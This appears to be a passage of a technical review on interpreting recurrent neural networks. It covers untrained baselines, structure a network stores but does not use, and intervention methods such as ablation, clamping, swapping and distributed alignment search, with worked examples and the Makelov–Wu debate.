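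The control rules out the explanation that correct actions are enough. Three pairs is also about what one would expect from the control. The maze agent has four actions, and averaging the random states over a loop cancels most of the noise, leaving mainly the proportion of steps spent on each action. These four proportions add up to one, so only three can vary independently.

But this control is much more random than a real untrained network. Each state is drawn separately, so it does not depend on the previous state or on what the agent sees. In an untrained network driven by the trained agent's observations, each state would depend on both, and that alone might make the average state follow the agent's path. Using such a network as the control would test for inherited structure more directly.

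The loops need a similar check. Li and colleagues prove that a contracting network driven by a repeating input settles into a loop, whether or not it has been trained. In their untrained networks, small differences grew instead of shrinking, so those networks were not contracting. Untrained networks with smaller weights, like those of Tiňo and colleagues, should form loops when given the same repeating observations.

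In a further experiment, the researchers started a trained network from 100,000 random states and repeatedly fed it a recorded sequence of observations. Many of the resulting loops were stable but produced the wrong actions, so they could not have sustained themselves in the real maze, where the agent's actions determine what it sees next. A loop's closed shape is therefore less informative about what training contributed than whether the loop produces the actions that sustain it.

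### Comparing a network before and after training

An interpretation method can appear to succeed even on an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which re-express a language model's activity as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. It reports that the usual automatic scores can make these features look meaningful even when the model has random weights. Good average scores are therefore not evidence that a trained model's features contain anything extra, though the paper does not claim that they contain nothing extra.

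*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI researchers should study how models change during training, recommends comparing a trained model with its random initialisation. It adds that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a model's output, look plausible even before training. These models are not RNNs, but an interpretable projection of a trained RNN is likewise better evidence of what the network learned if the same method gives a different picture of the untrained network.

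Comparing recordings from before and after training can also support a claim of learning. For the two-squares task, researchers had recorded neurons before training, while monkeys watched the same squares without having to report whether the locations matched. When Kobak and colleagues applied dPCA to these earlier recordings, the first stimulus and interaction components looked much as they did after training, but the decision and memory components were absent.

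The interaction component corresponded to the location of the second square, so it makes sense that it appeared before training, as a response to what the monkeys saw. The other components were absent before training, which is good evidence that they are not by-products of dPCA or of the stimuli. Learning alone may not explain the difference, because the untrained monkeys also had no decision to make. Kobak and colleagues mention the result only briefly and do not show the plots.

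With an RNN, the researcher can keep the task identical and compare the same units before and after training. A fair comparison requires some care:

1. Save the starting weights, and run both versions of the network on the same inputs with the same noise.
2. Fit the axes separately in each version. Axes fitted to the trained network would favour it, because the untrained network may separate the conditions along other directions.
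3. Compare the separation on held-out trials and the variance in the original units of activity.
4. Repeat the comparison for several random starts, using the same method of setting the starting weights as in the real training runs.

In the motion and colour task, this comparison would probably show motion curves spreading apart in both versions. A difference between contexts would be more informative. If an untrained network responds almost linearly, the cue shifts its state without changing the effect of motion, so motion should separate equally well under either cue. Langdon and Engel found that irrelevant motion was suppressed along their behaviourally relevant axis, and this suppression is therefore a better candidate for learned structure than the motion signal itself.

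### A trained readout can use inherited structure

A trained network may still depend on a pattern that existed before training. Kolen points out that the states of a random network already cluster by recent inputs, so an output function can attach the correct label to each cluster. Training may then consist largely of fitting the readout to these existing states.

Tiňo and colleagues measured how well the states of an untrained network can predict the next symbol. They divided the states into up to 300 regions, counted how often each symbol followed each region in the training data, and used those counts to predict new symbols. They then compared the results with those of fully trained networks. Their score is the average surprise at the next symbol, where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is the result of giving all four symbols equal probability.

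On a sequence from a chaotic laser, the untrained networks scored 0.17 and the trained ones 0.14 (lower is better). Untrained recurrent weights were enough for nearly all the improvement over guessing. The second task used nested strings such as 1243, in which every 1 needs a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, in reverse order. Predicting these strings requires remembering more than the last few symbols. The untrained networks scored 0.68 on this task and the trained ones 0.52, close to the best possible score of about 0.48. Tiňo and colleagues therefore recommend using predictions from untrained networks as the baseline for judging how much a network has learned.

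The equivalent test for any RNN is to freeze the recurrent and input weights at their starting values and train only the readout. If the frozen network performs as well as the fully trained one, inherited structure is enough for the task. If it performs worse, the fully trained network may still use some inherited structure, but that structure doesn't fully account for its performance.

The motion and colour task shows what might be missing. Suppose that the untrained network responds linearly, so that motion, colour and context each add their own contribution to the state. Consider the four conditions in which motion and colour conflict:

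| Motion | Colour | Cue | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Left | Motion | Right |
| Left | Right | Colour | Right |
| Right | Left | Colour | Left |
| Left | Right | Motion | Left |

The first two rows together contain each value of motion, colour and cue exactly once, and so do the last two. A linear readout of such a network must therefore give the same total for both pairs, so it cannot answer all four rows correctly. An untrained network can separate motion, colour and context perfectly and still be unable to do the task, because the readout needs activity that depends on combinations of them. A large random network with strongly nonlinear units may produce some of this activity without training, and the frozen-network test would show whether it is enough.

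## Task structure that is present but that the network does not use

A difference in activity between conditions can reappear on every new trial, be absent before training, and still have no effect on what the network does. Langdon and Engel found something close to this when they pushed a network's activity along their motion decoder's axis and the network's choices barely changed. To recognise such cases, we need a definition of "use" that is stricter than being able to decode a variable from the activity.

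### When a network uses a direction

Take a linear network with one output:

h(t+1) = W h(t) + U x(t)
z(t) = wᵀh(t)

Suppose we add a small amount δ of some pattern v to the activity at step t and leave the inputs alone. The state then differs by δWv one step later and by δWᵏv after k steps, so the output after k steps differs by

δ wᵀWᵏv

The direction v is unused if wᵀWᵏv = 0 for every integer k ≥ 0. The k = 0 term is the effect of v on the current output, and the other terms are its effects on later outputs through the recurrent connections. In a network of N units, checking k = 0 to N − 1 is enough, because every higher power of W is a weighted sum of the lower ones. Control engineers call a direction that meets this condition unobservable.

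Whether a linear network uses a direction v does not depend on its state, its inputs or the size of the push along v. In a nonlinear network, it can depend on all three. For example, a unit that sets negative values to zero does not pass on a push that leaves its value negative. We can still define use by comparing two copies of the network that start in the same state and receive the same inputs and noise. If adding δv to the state of one copy changes its later output, the network uses v. A claim that v is unused should therefore specify the states, the inputs, the size of the push and how much change in the output counts.

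Krause, Cook and colleagues, in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, give a reason to test the states that a network visits. They trained 100-unit networks on a version of the motion and colour task, then looked for the components of W whose removal most changed the network's next state. Fifteen components found along the network's own trajectories were enough to rebuild a network that performed about as well as the original, but a network rebuilt from 15 components found at random states performed much worse.

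The choice of v also matters, because a variable's decoder and encoder can give opposite answers. Suppose that r is relevant to the task, q is irrelevant, and two units carry

x₁ = r + q
x₂ = q

with the output x₁ − x₂ = r. Changing q moves the activity along the encoder (1, 1), which leaves the output alone. But the decoder that reads out q is (0, 1), and a push of δ along it changes the output by −δ. Someone who pushed along the decoder would wrongly conclude that the output depends on q.

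A network can solve a task correctly with this kind of cancellation. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every possible solution for a two-layer linear network without recurrent connections. The general formula allows irrelevant inputs to overlap with relevant ones in the hidden layer, as long as the readout weights cancel the interference.

### A network that stores context without using it

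The smallest example of unused structure in a recurrent network has two variables:

a(t+1) = a(t) + s(t)
g(t+1) = g(t)
output = a(t)

Here a adds up the evidence, and g stores the context cue as +α or −α. An earlier stage selects the evidence s(t), passing on motion after the motion cue and colour after the colour cue. In the notation above, W is the identity matrix, w is (1, 0) and the context direction v is (0, 1), so wᵀWᵏv = 0 for every k and the network does not use the context stored in g.

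If the evidence is scaled so that a has a variance of 1 across conditions and time steps, the variance of g is α². Context then accounts for α²/(1 + α²) of the total variance, which is 50 per cent at α = 1 and 90 per cent at α = 3. When α is greater than 1, the first principal component is context, even though α does not affect the output.

To make the example look more like a trained network, we can spread the two variables over 50 units by setting h = ap + gq, where p and q are orthogonal patterns of equal length. Most units then respond to both evidence and context. Given labels for the selected evidence and the context, dPCA recovers a and g as separate components. If we plot both against time, the trajectories form two parallel fans, one for each context, with the curves in each fan ordered by evidence. We might naturally caption this plot as showing that the network moves to a different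 region for each context and integrates the appropriate evidence there.

That caption would be reasonable for a different network, in which g does the selecting. Let m(t) be the motion evidence and c(t) the colour evidence, and replace the first equation with

a(t+1) = a(t) + ½(1 + g/α) m(t) + ½(1 − g/α) c(t)

The network adds only motion when g is +α and only colour when g is −α. On every trial, a and g take the same values as in the first network, so any analysis of the recorded activity gives the same result for both networks, regardless of the number of trials or the significance test.

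We can tell the two networks apart by changing g. Suppose the cue is "motion", the motion evidence is 0.1 per step and the colour evidence is −0.1. After ten steps, a is 1 in both networks. If we then flip the sign of g and run ten more steps, a rises to 2 in the first network and falls back to 0 in the second.

Even in the second network, the effect of changing g depends on the inputs. Adding δ to g changes the output by δ/(2α) times the sum of m − c over the following steps. On trials where the motion and colour evidence are equal, this sum is zero, so flipping the context does not change the output. A researcher who tested only those trials would wrongly conclude that the network does not use context.

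### Spurious scaffolds

The parallel fans in the first network are a spurious scaffold, an orderly arrangement of trajectories in a projection that seems to organise the computation although the output does not depend on it. Unlike a sampling artefact, the fans reappear on new trials. They may be inherited, if the untrained network already retained information about the cue, but training could also have produced them, for instance on an earlier task that required remembering the context. Inherited structure is not always a spurious scaffold, because the output can depend on it.

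In papers on RNNs, a scaffold is usually something the network relies on, and "spurious scaffold" is not an established term. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan and Williams use "computational scaffold" for features such as a network's fixed points (states that do not change over time) and the transitions between them. They found that this scaffold was often the same across architectures, while the geometry of the activity varied greatly. Hawes and Nolan use "scaffold" for the weaker part of the recurrent connectivity, which corrects errors in the agent's estimate of its location.

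*LOOPER* (2020) introduces a method for extracting a computation from neural activity. It refers to the scaffold "actually used" by a monkey's brain and by an RNN trained on a similar memory task. The method found the same branching pattern in both, which is good evidence that their activity is arranged in the same way. But no method that works from activity alone could distinguish the two networks in the previous example, so the claim that the brain and the RNN use this scaffold needs separate evidence.

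### Rule units that the network could do without

Trained networks can develop task structure that their performance does not seem to depend on. In *Epiphenomenal representations of abstract rules in a connectionist model*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that combined a recurrent network with an associative memory. Its task was a matching task in which the correct response depended on a rule. Some units in the recurrent network came to respond to the rule, much as neurons do in the brain. Ablating these units (removing their contribution) had minimal impact on performance, while ablating other units could severely degrade it.

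The second result matters for brain research because damage to a brain region containing rule neurons may impair performance by harming other cells nearby. The impairment alone would not establish that the animal uses the rule neurons. In the agent, AlKhamissi and colleagues could test the two groups of units separately.

The result is stronger evidence that the network can do without the units that respond most clearly to the rule than that it does not use the rule. Removing those units may leave the same information spread more thinly across the others, and the associative memory might also have given the network another way to do the task.

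Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found that ablating units can miss functions that population directions reveal. They trained RNNs on 11 cognitive tasks and tested whether two of the tasks relied on separate parts of the network. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. Their score for this separation is high when removing one part harms only the first task and removing another harms only the second.

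In networks with a smooth, saturating response function (tanh), ablating the units that seemed specialised for each task gave a score of 0.00. Saha and colleagues also ablated groups of directions, chosen so that each group could perform its own task. This gave a score of 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles and 0.47 when they did not. An equivalent test for the rule agent would remove the rule direction from the whole population.

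### When the leading components do not resemble the output

The size of the output weights at the start of training can determine whether a plot of the leading components looks anything like the output. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, explain this by writing the output as

z(t) = ρ(t) ‖w‖ ‖h(t)‖

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the output weights and the activity, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. A network that has to be stable despite noise can't make its activity very small. If the output weights are large, training therefore has to make ρ small, or the output would be too big. Most of the activity then lies nearly at right angles to the output weights, and Schuessler and colleagues call the dynamics oblique. With small output weights, the activity has to line up with them, and the dynamics are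 aligned.

In one study, networks were trained to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a cue. The first two principal components of the networks' activity reproduced the output almost perfectly when the output weights were small (R² = 0.99), but reproduced almost none of it when the weights were large (R² = 0.005). With large weights, it took eight components to get R² above 0.9. In the plane of the first two, the trajectories for the two cues rotated in the same direction, although the outputs rotated in opposite directions. The usual settings in standard software produce large output weights, so many published networks may be oblique, meaning that their largest activity components contribute little to the output.

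Still, the network does use these leading components. When Schuessler and colleagues briefly pushed the oblique network along its first principal component, the output was out of phase from then on. A push of the same size along the output weights made the output jump immediately by a large amount, but the network soon returned to the correct output. In the linear notation, wᵀv is close to zero for the leading components, but wᵀWᵏv is not zero for some later k. The plot is misleading about the output, even though the activity it shows helps generate that output.

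### Irrelevant stimuli and the cost of keeping them

Whether a network represents something irrelevant can depend on training settings that have little to do with the task. In *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2024) trained 50-unit RNNs to predict a reward that depended on the combination of a colour and a shape. Each network received the colour first, then the shape, drawn in thick or thin lines, while the colour stayed on. Line width was never relevant, and colour became relevant only when the shape appeared.

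They varied two settings: the noise in each unit and the penalty on high activity. With 25 combinations and ten networks for each, they trained 250 networks. Nearly all the combinations produced high performance, but the activity differed:

| Noise | Activity penalty | Colour before the shape appears | Line width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Easy to decode | Easy to decode |
| High | Low | Easy to decode | Hard to decode |
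| Medium | Medium | Fairly hard to decode | Hard to decode |

A clean "width" component in one of the low-noise networks would therefore be better evidence of how the researchers trained it than of how it solves the task. Much of this structure probably comes from the initial input weights. When Stroud and colleagues started training with large random input weights, a decoder could read out every feature almost perfectly before training, and learning did not change that. When they started with input weights of zero, decoding of width stayed close to chance throughout. These networks seem to keep irrelevant information from their inputs unless noise or the activity penalty makes it a disadvantage.

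We can partly work out, without intervening, whether such a network uses width. A network that is always right gives the same answer for thick and thin lines. Replacing its state on a thick-line trial with its state on the matching thin-line trial would therefore leave the answer unchanged, so the width difference as a whole does not affect the choice. But parts of that difference could still affect the output and cancel one another, as in the example with r and q.

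The colour results also show the opposite problem, in which a plot misses information that the network will need. Stroud and colleagues trained two-unit networks so that they could see the full state. With medium noise and a medium penalty, the colour input typically pushed both units below their activation threshold. A plot of their activity would have shown nothing, but the same input helped to determine the answer once the shape appeared. The larger networks used a similar mechanism, although colour remained decodable above chance.

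### Variance is a poor guide to importance

In the two-variable network, an unused variable could take up 90 per cent of the variance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe the reverse case, where a variable the network uses takes up very little. They discuss a feedforward network trained to output two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It computed both perfectly on new inputs, but just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent.

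Easy features tend to take up more variance than hard ones, partly because networks tend to learn them first, and features learned first tend to take up more variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed this gap. The network can also represent a hard feature in several different formats, which spreads its variance over more dimensions.

The same problem affects interventions, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on from a plot or a decoder. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a successful intervention confirms that a feature matters, but not that the researcher has found every feature that matters. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other contributions to the output and make one mechanism look like the only one.

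Krause and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the connections. One of their networks needed 88 of the 100 highest-variance components of W to match its original performance, but only about 15 components when they chose them by their effect on the dynamics.

In principle, an orderly plot of a network's activity can be very far from the computation the network performs. Braun and colleagues took a feedforward network trained to recognise handwritten digits and altered its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit. But this took a special optimisation procedure. When they had trained the network normally, from small random weights, similar digits had similar hidden activity.

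Ordinary training seems to favour solutions that are easier to interpret. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that trained RNNs tend to settle on simple solutions, which often suit methods such as targeted dimensionality reduction. This may be why plots from these methods are often informative, but a network with a simple solution can also contain structure it does not use, as the two-variable network does.

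### Unused on this task, but perhaps not on another

The main objection to calling structure "unused" is that researchers have usually tested only one task with one range of inputs. Hawes and Nolan found an example in their virtual-track agents. Holding the third principal component fixed made little difference at the speeds used in training but impaired performance when the distribution of speeds changed. The first 15 components were enough for over 99 per cent of rewards at the training speeds, while new speeds required more than 35. A researcher who tested only the training speeds would have dismissed components that the agents needed in order to generalise.

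Unused activity can also make a later task easier to learn. Suppose we retrain the readout of the two-variable network so that its output becomes a + 1 in one context and a − 1 in the other. The readout weight on g starts at zero. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with learning rate η, raises it to ηα, which moves the output by ηα × α = ηα² towards its new target. The output therefore moves nine times as far in the first step at α = 3 as at α = 1. If the network had not stored the context, the readout could not learn the new task. Stroud and colleagues similarly note that a stimulus that is irrelevant now may become relevant in a future task.

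*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) finds that task-irrelevant stimuli add fluctuations to learning, which can make representations change gradually over long periods. Its mathematical derivations cover only linear networks.

Projections of activity cannot reveal everything that will affect learning, even if they include unused directions. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) constructed two linear RNNs with different weights but identical activity and outputs. Adding noise to the inputs did not distinguish them. When both then trained on the same task, only one got stuck on a plateau for a while.

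Extra activity can make a network more or less robust, depending on where the noise is. If small random errors with variance σ² affect each readout weight in the two-variable network, the output error has variance σ²(1 + α²), which is 2σ² at α = 1 and 10σ² at α = 3. If the network did not store context, the variance would be σ². Braun and colleagues prove more generally that, in their two-layer networks, the solutions most robust to noise in the weights keep both the hidden activity and the readout weights small, and that the hidden activity in these solutions has to reflect the structure of the task.

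According to Schuessler and colleagues, a network with large output weights needs large activity, much of it potentially unrelated to the task, to withstand noise and perturbations. A direction that has no effect in a noise-free simulation may therefore matter when noise is present.

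## Tests that intervene on the network's activity

In the two-variable example, flipping the context partway through a trial showed which of two networks with identical activity used the context. We can intervene in the same way on any component of a trained network's activity, but we have to decide what to change, by how much, and what to compare the result with.

### Removing, clamping and swapping

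Take a component with decoder axis d and encoder axis e. Measure the state h from its average, so that a value of 0 means "average". To give the component a new value p, replace h with

h′ = h + e (p − d·h)/(d·e)

and let the network run on from h′. The decoder now reads p, and the state has moved only along e. The three main interventions differ in where p comes from:

| Intervention | New value p | Supports use | Counts against use |
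| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal (ablation) | 0, the average | The output stops depending on the variable, but the network still does everything else | The output stays the same on trials where the variable should matter |
| Clamping | A value the researcher chooses | The output follows the chosen value | The output is the same whatever the value |
| Swapping | The component's value on another trial | The output becomes the one that the other trial's value calls for | The output still suits the original trial |

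Removing activity gives the weakest evidence that the network uses it, because many kinds of damage make a network perform worse. Clamping or swapping activity lets researchers predict a particular new output, which is much less likely to occur by accident.

Suppose we swap the context component between a "motion" trial and a "colour" trial in the motion and colour task. If the network uses that component, its choice should follow the wrong feature. But motion and colour call for the same choice in half of the conditions, so a network unaffected by the swap would still give the predicted answer half the time. Only the trials on which motion and colour conflict are informative.

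The result also depends on when we remove the context component. If we remove it while the cue is on, the input can restore it at the next step. Removing it during the gap after the cue is a better test, although the network may still rebuild it from the rest of its activity. Removing it at every step prevents this but also blocks anything else that passes through the same direction.

### Which axis to remove

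For a principal component, d and e are the same. Demixed PCA (dPCA) gives two different axes, and "removing the component" could mean deleting all activity along either one. The two operations have different effects, as the earlier two-unit example shows. Unit 1 carries a signal plus noise, s + n, and unit 2 carries only the noise, n. The encoder is (1, 0) and the decoder is (1, −1). The last two columns show the effect on a network that outputs the signal and on one that doesn't use it:

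| Operation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output x₁ − x₂ | Output x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | s + n | n | s | n |
| Delete activity along the decoder | n + s/2 | n + s/2 | 0 | n + s/2 |
| Delete activity along the encoder | 0 | n | −n | n |
| Use the formula above with p = 0 | n | n | 0 | n |

Deleting the decoder axis spreads the signal over both units instead of removing it. Unit 2 did not carry the signal before, so the deletion changes the output of the network that outputs x₂, even though that network does not use the signal. A researcher who saw the change would wrongly conclude that the network uses it.

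Deleting the encoder axis removes the signal, but it also removes the noise from unit 1. In the first network, that noise cancelled the noise in unit 2, so the output becomes −n instead of 0. If n were a second task variable, such as the decision, the deletion would damage the decision as well. If a network outputs x₁ and n has nine times as much variance as s, the signal accounts for 10 per cent of the output's variance, but deleting the encoder axis removes all of that variance.

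The formula uses the decoder to measure the component and the encoder to subtract it, which removes s and leaves n unchanged. Researchers usually have this operation in mind. For several components, with decoders in the rows of D and encoders in the columns of F, the equivalent is h′ = h − F(DF)⁻¹Dh.

### Controls of the same size

If performance falls after a removal, the next step is to check whether removing something else of the same size does as much harm. A random direction is too weak a control because it usually holds very little of the variance, like the random planes discussed earlier.

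We can build a fairer control by matching the variance:

1. Pick a, a random mixture of leading principal components that holds more variance than the component under test.
2. Pick b, a random direction at right angles to a that holds less.
3. Rotate from a towards b, using u = a cos θ + b sin θ. The variance along u changes smoothly, so it matches the target at some angle.
4. Delete the activity along u, run the network, and repeat with new choices of a and b.

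If the real component does more harm than all of 99 such controls, the p-value is 0.01. A control for a subspace of several dimensions must have the same number of dimensions and the same total variance. For dPCA components, the control must match the variance of the change in the state, which depends on the operation. In the two-unit example, where n has variance v, deleting the decoder axis reduces the total variance by ½, deleting the encoder axis reduces it by 1 + v, and using the formula reduces it by 1.

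If removing a control component impairs the task as much as removing the real one, then the real component is no more important than other activity of the same size, though the network may still use it. A component for a different task variable is often a more informative control, because each removal should then impair a different part of the task. For swaps, a good control is to exchange values between trials that agree on the variable. If this changes the network's answer, the swap itself is disrupting the network.

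### Clamping an agent's location

Hawes and Nolan used clamping to study the agents introduced earlier, which had to stop in a reward zone on a virtual track. The track is 200 units long and the zone runs from 95 to 105. At each step the agent chooses to stop or go, and "go" moves it forward by a random amount. Their main example agent had 512 recurrent units. It received a cue in the zone on half of the trials and had to rely on its speed input on the rest.

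At every step, the intervention converted the network's activity into principal components, changed some of their values, and converted the result back into unit activity. Both the output layers and the next recurrent step received the altered activity.

They first kept only the leading components and held the others at their averages. Four components were enough to track location, but the agent performed worse than normal. To collect over 99 per cent of rewards, it needed the 15 components mentioned earlier, or more than 35 at new speeds. The number of components needed therefore also depends on the standard of performance.

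Clamping single components at their averages gave less clear-cut results. The first, second and fourth were necessary for both performance and tracking location. Clamping the sixth, which holds 4.1 per cent of the variance, cut uncued performance by 93 per cent but had little effect on how well location could be decoded. The amount of variance removed doesn't explain this drop, because the third component by definition holds more variance than the sixth, yet clamping it did little at the training speeds.

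The most convincing experiment clamped the first two components at the values they normally take at a chosen place on the track. The agent never stopped if that place was far from the reward zone, but stopped all along the track if the place was in the zone or just before it. Even a cue triggered stopping only if the chosen place was near the zone. General damage could explain why an agent never stops, but not why its behaviour depended in this way on which place was chosen.

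Hawes and Nolan also checked that clamping the sixth component had not pushed the network into abnormal activity. The trajectory stayed on its usual path, and each unit stayed within its usual range. In comparison, multiplying all the recurrent weights by 1.1 drove the activity far from its usual path and cut rewards to 12.8 per cent. The check is useful but not strict, because every unit can be within its own range while the combination is new. For example, if two units are always equal and range from 0 to 1, the state (0, 1) passes a unit-by-unit check even though the network never reaches it.

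They then intervened on the weights by splitting the recurrent weight matrix W into modes, ordered by strength, and rebuilding it from the strongest ones. The network needed five modes to earn over 75 per cent of rewards at the training speeds, but at least 224 to earn over 99 per cent. They conclude that accurate performance requires high-rank connectivity, meaning a weight matrix that a small number of modes cannot replace.

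Their clamping result suggests a more limited conclusion. If the columns of P are the 15 leading component directions, clamping the other components at their averages means the next step receives WPPᵀh plus a constant, and WPPᵀ has rank at most 15. A network with a recurrent matrix of rank at most 15 can therefore earn over 99 per cent of rewards at the training speeds, if we choose the matrix to suit the activity. The figure of 224 comes from discarding modes in order of strength, so it shows that the weak modes are important, but not that the task needs 224 independent modes. Krause and colleagues found a similar gap between components chosen by strength and components chosen by their effect on the dynamics.

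Choosing which units to manipulate by their weights in the leading components was also unreliable. Hawes and Nolan could shift the agent's stopping place by manipulating fewer than 2 per cent of the units when they chose them by their measured effect on behaviour, but they needed larger groups when they chose by weight.

### States the network never visits

An intervention can produce a state that never occurs in normal operation, and the network's response to that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Suppose two components of a network's activity always lie on a circle of radius 1, as they might if the network tracks a direction. One trial is at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). If we copy the first coordinate from the first trial into the second, we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025)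 proves that for most shapes of normal activity, swapping coordinates will eventually produce such states. It also shows that three popular intervention methods produce them in practice.

Removal can cause the same problem. If a network stores context as +α or −α, the average value is 0, which never occurs on a normal trial. Swapping avoids this problem because the new value comes from a real trial, though its combination with the rest of the state may still be new.

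The Mahalanobis distance can be used to detect unusual states. It measures how far a state is from the average, relative to how much the activity normally varies in each direction. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting the models that score a language model's answers during training, flags any state with a distance above 2. It then labels the change harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output, and potentially harmful otherwise.

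That threshold would be far too low for a whole network state. In 50 dimensions, ordinary states are typically at a distance of about √50 ≈ 7, so the library's rule would flag nearly all of them. A better cut-off is the 95th percentile of the distances on ordinary held-out trials. Even then, the measure misses holes in the distribution, such as the centre of the circle, which has a distance of 0 although the network never goes there. Measuring the distance to the nearest ordinary states would reveal that the centre is unusual.

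An intervention can correctly identify what a network uses even if it puts the network in an unusual state or has a large effect. To measure how well detectors separate harmful cases from harmless ones, we need examples where we know which is which. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates them by adding pathways that don't affect a pretrained model's normal answers. If an intervention works by activating one of these pathways, we know its effect is misleading. The same approach should work for RNNs, because we can add units that stay silent on every ordinary trial.

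### Redundant copies

Interventions can also miss a component that the network uses. Suppose two components, c₁ and c₂, carry the evidence equally, and the network chooses the right-hand option if c₁ + c₂ is positive. Removing either one halves the sum but never changes its sign, so accuracy stays at 100 per cent. Accuracy falls only when an intervention removes both, which leaves the network with no evidence for its choice.

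In this example, measuring the size of the output as well as the choice would reveal each copy's role. That measurement would not help if a backup became active only after the removal. Researchers have found such backups in language models, where later parts of the model compensate for the loss of an earlier part.

This is a particular concern with dPCA, which often returns several components for each variable, so removing only the first leaves the others in place. A reasonable procedure is to remove all the components for a variable, refit a decoder to the altered activity, and continue until the variable can no longer be decoded on new trials. Each round removes more activity, so the matched controls have to remove more too. If the network still performs normally at the end, that is much stronger evidence that it doesn't use the variable than normal performance after removing a single axis.

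### Directions chosen for their effect

PCA and dPCA choose axes from the activity alone, while other methods choose them by intervening on the network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a hypothesis about the steps of a computation, then adjusts a direction or subspace until swapping activity along it produces the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a direction may have no role in the network's normal operation, even though its demonstrated effect on behaviour seems like stronger evidence than a projection.

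The paper's simplest example is a network with three hidden units. An input x produces the state (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Unit 3 passes the input to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

In a trial with x = 1, swapping in the activity from a trial with x = 5 only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the correct value for x = 5, although unit 3 is unchanged. The difference between the trials along this direction comes from the disconnected unit 1, and the swap transfers half of it to the dormant unit 2. Swapping either of these units alone would leave the output at 1.

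The same thing can happen in an RNN. Suppose we add a third variable, b, to the two-variable network that stores context in g without using it. This variable is 0 on every ordinary trial, but it is added to the output. We then take a trial with g = −α and replace its activity along the direction that weights g and b equally with the activity from a trial with g = +α. Both g and b rise by α. The change in b raises the output by α, although the network never uses context on ordinary trials.

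dPCA's encoder axes protect against this. They lie within the span of the activity that varies with the labelled variable, so they give no weight to a unit like b that never varies. A direction trained for its effect on the output has no such restriction.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the problem in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one of them gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient, and it does so partly by keeping track of which name came first. Earlier work had found that one feedforward layer, layer 8, contributed little to this. DAS nevertheless found a direction in that layer which seemed to carry the order of the names:

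| What the researchers swapped | Drop in preference for the correct name | Answers switched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The DAS direction in layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the activity in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| A DAS direction in the model's main pathway | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

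Most of the layer 8 effect depended on activity that cannot reach the output, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. By contrast, the direction in the main pathway, to which every layer adds its results, kept most of its effect without the part that cannot reach the output. The method can therefore also find directions that the model uses.

They also ran DAS on a layer with random weights in place of the trained ones. They added the change that each swap made in the random layer's output to the real layer's output. The direction it found had an even stronger effect than the one from the trained layer. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so a successful swap can't be evidence that the trained layer learned to represent them.

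### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these effects are facts about how activity is distributed across a network, and that the test for an illusion can reject a good explanation.

They demonstrate this with unit 3 of the small network, which does pass on the input. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part with no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas swapping along the full direction raises it to 5. The direction therefore loses 80 per cent of its effect and fails the test.

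This calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. With rescaling, the output becomes 5 and the good direction passes, but so does the misleading one, because in a network with a single output, every direction that affects the output leaves a remainder pointing the same way. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as the good one. Either way, the test doesn't separate the good direction from the misleading one in this network, so Wu and colleagues' broader point about the test still holds.

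Wu and colleagues also criticise the language-model experiments. The layer 8 swap changed only about 4 per cent of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. The measure of preference can also be misleading. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference drops by half, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model contribute to the answer, so changing one of them would rarely switch it. In another experiment, on factual knowledge, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction could be specific to that pair.

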